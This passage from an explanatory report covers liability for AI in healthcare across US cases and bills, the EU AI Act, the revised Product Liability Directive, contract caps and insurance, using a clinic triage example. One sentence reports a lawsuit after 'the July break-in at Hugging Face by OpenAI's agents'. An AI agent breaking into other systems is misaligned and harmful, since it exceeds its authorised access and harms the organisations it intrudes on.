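Federal law also bars most state-law claims about a device's design if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put the device through its full approval process. Most AI devices reach the market through a lighter process called clearance, which usually doesn't bar those claims. As Bettelheim notes, the FDA regulates only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and much of the AI in healthcare does not.

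### An airline's chatbot and a vendor's hiring software

Courts and tribunals outside medicine have considered whether an organisation can avoid responsibility for what its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

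The decision concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts. It supports a claim against a clinic whose software gives patients wrong advice. It does not settle whether the clinic could recover the damages from its vendor, because the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and whoever supplied the chatbot.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the vendor's own liability. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. On July 12, 2024, a federal court in California let his claims under federal discrimination law proceed. It ruled that he had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had handed over part of their traditional job of selecting candidates. The court rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 it preliminarily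 allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

The agency argument comes from employment law, so a patient couldn't simply use the same argument. But the case weakens a vendor's claim that only the organisation using its software makes the decision. If Mobley wins, an employer and its vendor could both be liable for the same rejection.

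Blycha and colleagues describe a newer lawsuit, filed on November 16, 2026, in which California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing capable models without adequate safeguards. The case follows the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A ruling could influence what courts consider reasonable care by a developer, even though the case doesn't involve an injured patient.

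### Bills and the campaign to shield doctors

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The RISE Act would protect developers from many civil claims over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish specified information about the models. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. In the example, the RISE Act would help the developer and leave the clinic exposed to claims, while the AI LEAD Act would give the patient a clearer claim against the developer. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

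State AI laws have mostly dealt with study and disclosure. The AMA counted about 20 health-related AI bills that passed in 2024, most of which set up groups to study the subject. Utah and California required some disclosures to patients, and Colorado passed a law about what developers must tell deployers. The disclosure rules can help a patient discover that AI was involved in her care, but none of these laws determine who pays if she is injured.

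Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the injury, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. Utah is considering shared liability, according to Anderson. He pointed to Doctronic, a company that is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there and has bought malpractice insurance.

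In November 2026, the AMA called on legislators to shield doctors from liability, but this proposal does not yet protect anyone. If a state adopted the shield without the AMA's accompanying rules on vendors, a patient could lose her claim against the doctor and not gain one against anyone else.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of each party

The EU's AI Act regulates the supply chain before any harm occurs. It calls an organisation a "provider" if it develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the example, the developer is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the triage system, and the clinic is the deployer. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU, including American developers, if they supply the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

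Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts CVs, scores people for loans or helps to control surgical robots. Systems that triage emergency patients also count as high-risk. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy. It must also put its name on the system or its documentation, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*,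 so an injured patient would at least know whom to approach.

The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the system's instructions and assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). It must also monitor the system and report serious problems. The Act therefore makes the vendor responsible for most of the testing and documentation, whereas the usage policies described earlier put most of the responsibility on customers.

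### When a customer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the vendor's duties by changing the system. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

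If the clinic connected a general-purpose chatbot to its inbox and used it to triage emergencies, the third rule would make the clinic the provider, and it would have to do the risk management, documentation and other work required of providers.

The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that specific system. But under the version of the law in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes amendments from July 2026, it would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. This is much of the information that clinics otherwise struggle to get.

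However, the duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A ban on clinical use, like the one in Google's API terms, might be enough, but a policy that allows medical uses with human review probably wouldn't be. Providers that want to avoid the duty therefore have a reason to forbid high-risk uses, even if they expect some customers to ignore the ban.

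Fine-tuning changes the model as well as the system, so it can also change who counts as the model's provider. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified *model* only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A clinic would never use that much, but it could still become the provider of a high-risk *system* that contains the model.

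A vendor must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and other components, specifying the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so an open-weight language model would not qualify, though a narrow speech-to-text model might. It isn't clear how the developer of an open-weight language model could make written agreements with everyone who downloads it to build a high-risk product.

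The Act also exempts providers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation and information for companies that build on the models, if the licence is open and the weights and architecture are public. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, and it probably doesn't cover models whose terms restrict what people may use them for, as MedGemma's do. Publishing a whole triage system as open source wouldn't remove the high-risk duties.

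### The delayed timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are in the text published on EUR-Lex.

| Who must comply | From |
|---|---|
| Providers of new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
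| AI in products already regulated for safety, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so it does not yet give the clinic the duties of a new provider or require the developer to help the clinic.

Systems already on the market can stay exempt from the rules for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a listed triage system in November 2027, it can sell more copies of the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as one, which gives vendors a reason to keep an old model after a better one appears. A vendor that relies on an API may be unable to keep the old model, because the developer can retire it.

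The rules for medical devices could change again. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that devices stayed within the high-risk rules while industrial AI was exempted. The industry group had wanted AI requirements to apply to devices only through existing device law. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal that would move devices to the part of the Act where few of its requirements apply directly. The Commission can also limit particular duties where existing product law gives equal protection.

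Under the July amendments, an original provider that refuses to help a new one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The money goes to public budgets and the Act does not compensate anyone, so the patient needs another law to claim her losses.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly includes software and AI. The law firm Covington (2025) expects it to lead to more claims. An injured patient can recover for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. National law determines how much the patient gets for pain and suffering.

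The directive treats a model inside a product as a component. If a defect in the model makes the triage tool defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the vendor or the model's developer. The developer can defend itself by showing that the vendor's design or instructions caused the defect. It would probably be liable if the model misread "no chest pain since Tuesday", but not if the vendor's software had deleted the word "no".

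The clinic would not normally be liable under the directive if it bought a finished tool. It could be liable if it built a tool for its own use from a downloaded model, because the directive treats organisations that make products for themselves as manufacturers. If the clinic is not liable under the directive, the patient would have to show that it was at fault under national law.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. One wrong label doesn't prove a defect. If the tool misses four urgent messages in 100 and nurses miss eight, a court has to decide whether patients are entitled to expect better than a nurse. The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate, and developers rarely promise one.

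The patient gets help with proof, which matters because the evidence is mostly in the companies' hands. The rules work as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.
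3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

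The third step connects the directive to the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a court hearing a patient's lawsuit could presume that a product is defective if its vendor ignored them. Postponing the duties also postpones one of the patient's easier routes to compensation, though breaches of medical device law can already support the presumption.

Manufacturers remain responsible after the sale for software they still control. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that faulty updates and missing security updates can both lead to liability. If an update makes a product worse, the vendor can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it was sold. This gives vendors a strong reason to monitor models they call through an API.

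Non-commercial open-source software is outside the directive. If a volunteer publishes a model for free and a vendor builds it into a triage tool, the patient can claim from the vendor but not from the volunteer. A company that releases software for free is still covered if the release is part of its commercial activity, for instance if it collects users' personal data in return. The more a vendor relies on freely available components, the more likely it is to be the only manufacturer the patient can pursue.

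The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper with harmful health advice was not a defective product under the previous directive. A vendor might argue that a model's wrong label is likewise just information. That argument looks weak for a tool whose whole function is to sort patients, but it could be stronger for a chatbot that answers general questions.

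The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. A person who loses a loan or a job because of a faulty model can't claim compensation under it, though discrimination or data protection law may help. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money.

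### National gaps before the deadline

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws, and many are late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Of the countries that had not finished, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the furthest ahead. In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, Januschewsky reports.

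People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. An Austrian patient injured in January might therefore have to rely on existing law, which a court would interpret in line with the directive where the wording allowed. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so even in Hungary a triage tool sold in 2025 would normally remain under the old rules.

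National laws will also differ in ways that matter for AI. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland doesn't allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. A developer might use it for a previously unknown kind of model failure, but not for one it failed to test for. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold for presuming a defect. Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that, so courts may have to decide. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes another change, a longer final deadline for claims over injuries that take years to appear, which could help a patient whose cancer a model missed.

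The directive leaves out claims that depend on an organisation's fault, including most claims against a clinic that bought a finished tool. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive the proposal. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't compensate injured patients, so it can't replace liability rules.

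### "As is" licences, caps and indemnities

The law determines what a patient can claim, but contracts between companies can determine which of them ultimately pays. Open-weight models are often licensed "as is", without any promise that they work. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use, also excludes most liability for damage. If the vendor had built its tool on such a model, it would usually have no contractual claim against the developer, even for a serious fault.

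Commercial contracts more often limit liability than exclude it. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim. Suppose both contracts use this cap, and in that period the clinic paid the vendor $60,000 and the vendor paid the developer $12,000. A US court awards the patient $2 million and finds the developer 50% at fault, the vendor 30% and the clinic 20%. The patient collects the full amount from the clinic under joint and several liability. The clinic can recover money only through its contract with the vendor, which limits the recovery to $60,000.

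| | Share by fault | Final loss with caps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1,000,000 | $12,000 |
| Vendor | $600,000 | $48,000 |
| Clinic | $400,000 | $1,940,000 |

The clinic was 20% at fault but bears 97% of the loss. The vendor's cap would have to be at least $1.6 million, or almost 27 years of fees, for the clinic to pay only its own share. The cap is low because it depends on the price of the software, which has little to do with the harm a wrong label can cause. Caps of this kind will shrink as models get cheaper.

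A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. The patient could sue the developer directly, or in some states the clinic could ask the developer to contribute to the damages even without a contract between them. Either would have to show that the developer was liable to the patient, and US law is uncertain on that point.

In the EU, the patient would have a clearer claim against the vendor and the developer, and neither could use a contract to limit what it owes her. If she collected the equivalent of $2 million from the vendor, the cap in the developer's contract could prevent the vendor from recovering more than $12,000 of that from the developer. The same contract terms would therefore hurt the clinic most in the United States and the vendor most in Europe. Reed Smith advises companies to review how their contracts divide responsibility for updates and whether those contracts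 give them access to the information needed to defend a claim.

An indemnity could protect the clinic, but only against the kinds of claim it covers. Since 2023 several large developers have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over their models' outputs, which would not cover a claim over a missed heart attack. These indemnities also typically have exceptions, for example where the customer knew that its use infringed copyright or had turned off safety features.

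An indemnity can also require the customer to cover the vendor. If the clinic had agreed to one for any claim arising from its use of the tool, it couldn't keep even the $60,000.

A hospital with enough bargaining power can ask for a separate, higher cap on claims for physical injury. With a $1 million cap, the clinic's loss in the example would fall from $1.94 million to $1 million. The hospital can also ask that no cap apply to gross negligence, though to use that exception it would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

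### Gaps in insurance

Insurance may cover some of the remaining loss. If the clinic's malpractice policy paid up to $1 million per claim, the clinic would have to pay the other $940,000 itself. The policy might not cover the clinic's promise to indemnify the vendor, because insurers often exclude liability that a policyholder takes on by contract.

Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, including, in one version, claims for bodily injury. The effect on a clinic may be limited, because its malpractice policy normally covers mistakes in care and a general liability policy often does not. But the clinic needs to check that its malpractice insurer hasn't added a similar exclusion.

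The vendor may be in a worse position. Technology companies usually buy professional liability insurance for faulty software, but those policies often exclude bodily injury, which the general liability policy is meant to cover. If that policy excludes generative AI, neither will pay for the patient's heart damage. For the EU, Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions and to check whether they cover the newly included kinds of harm, such as psychological injury.

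A patient who wins a judgment may not be able to collect all of it if the clinic has too little insurance. If the clinic has $1 million of cover and $200,000 of its own, the patient can collect only $1.2 million of her $2 million, plus the $60,000 that the vendor owes the clinic. She bears the remaining $740,000 herself unless she can also establish a claim against the vendor or the developer.
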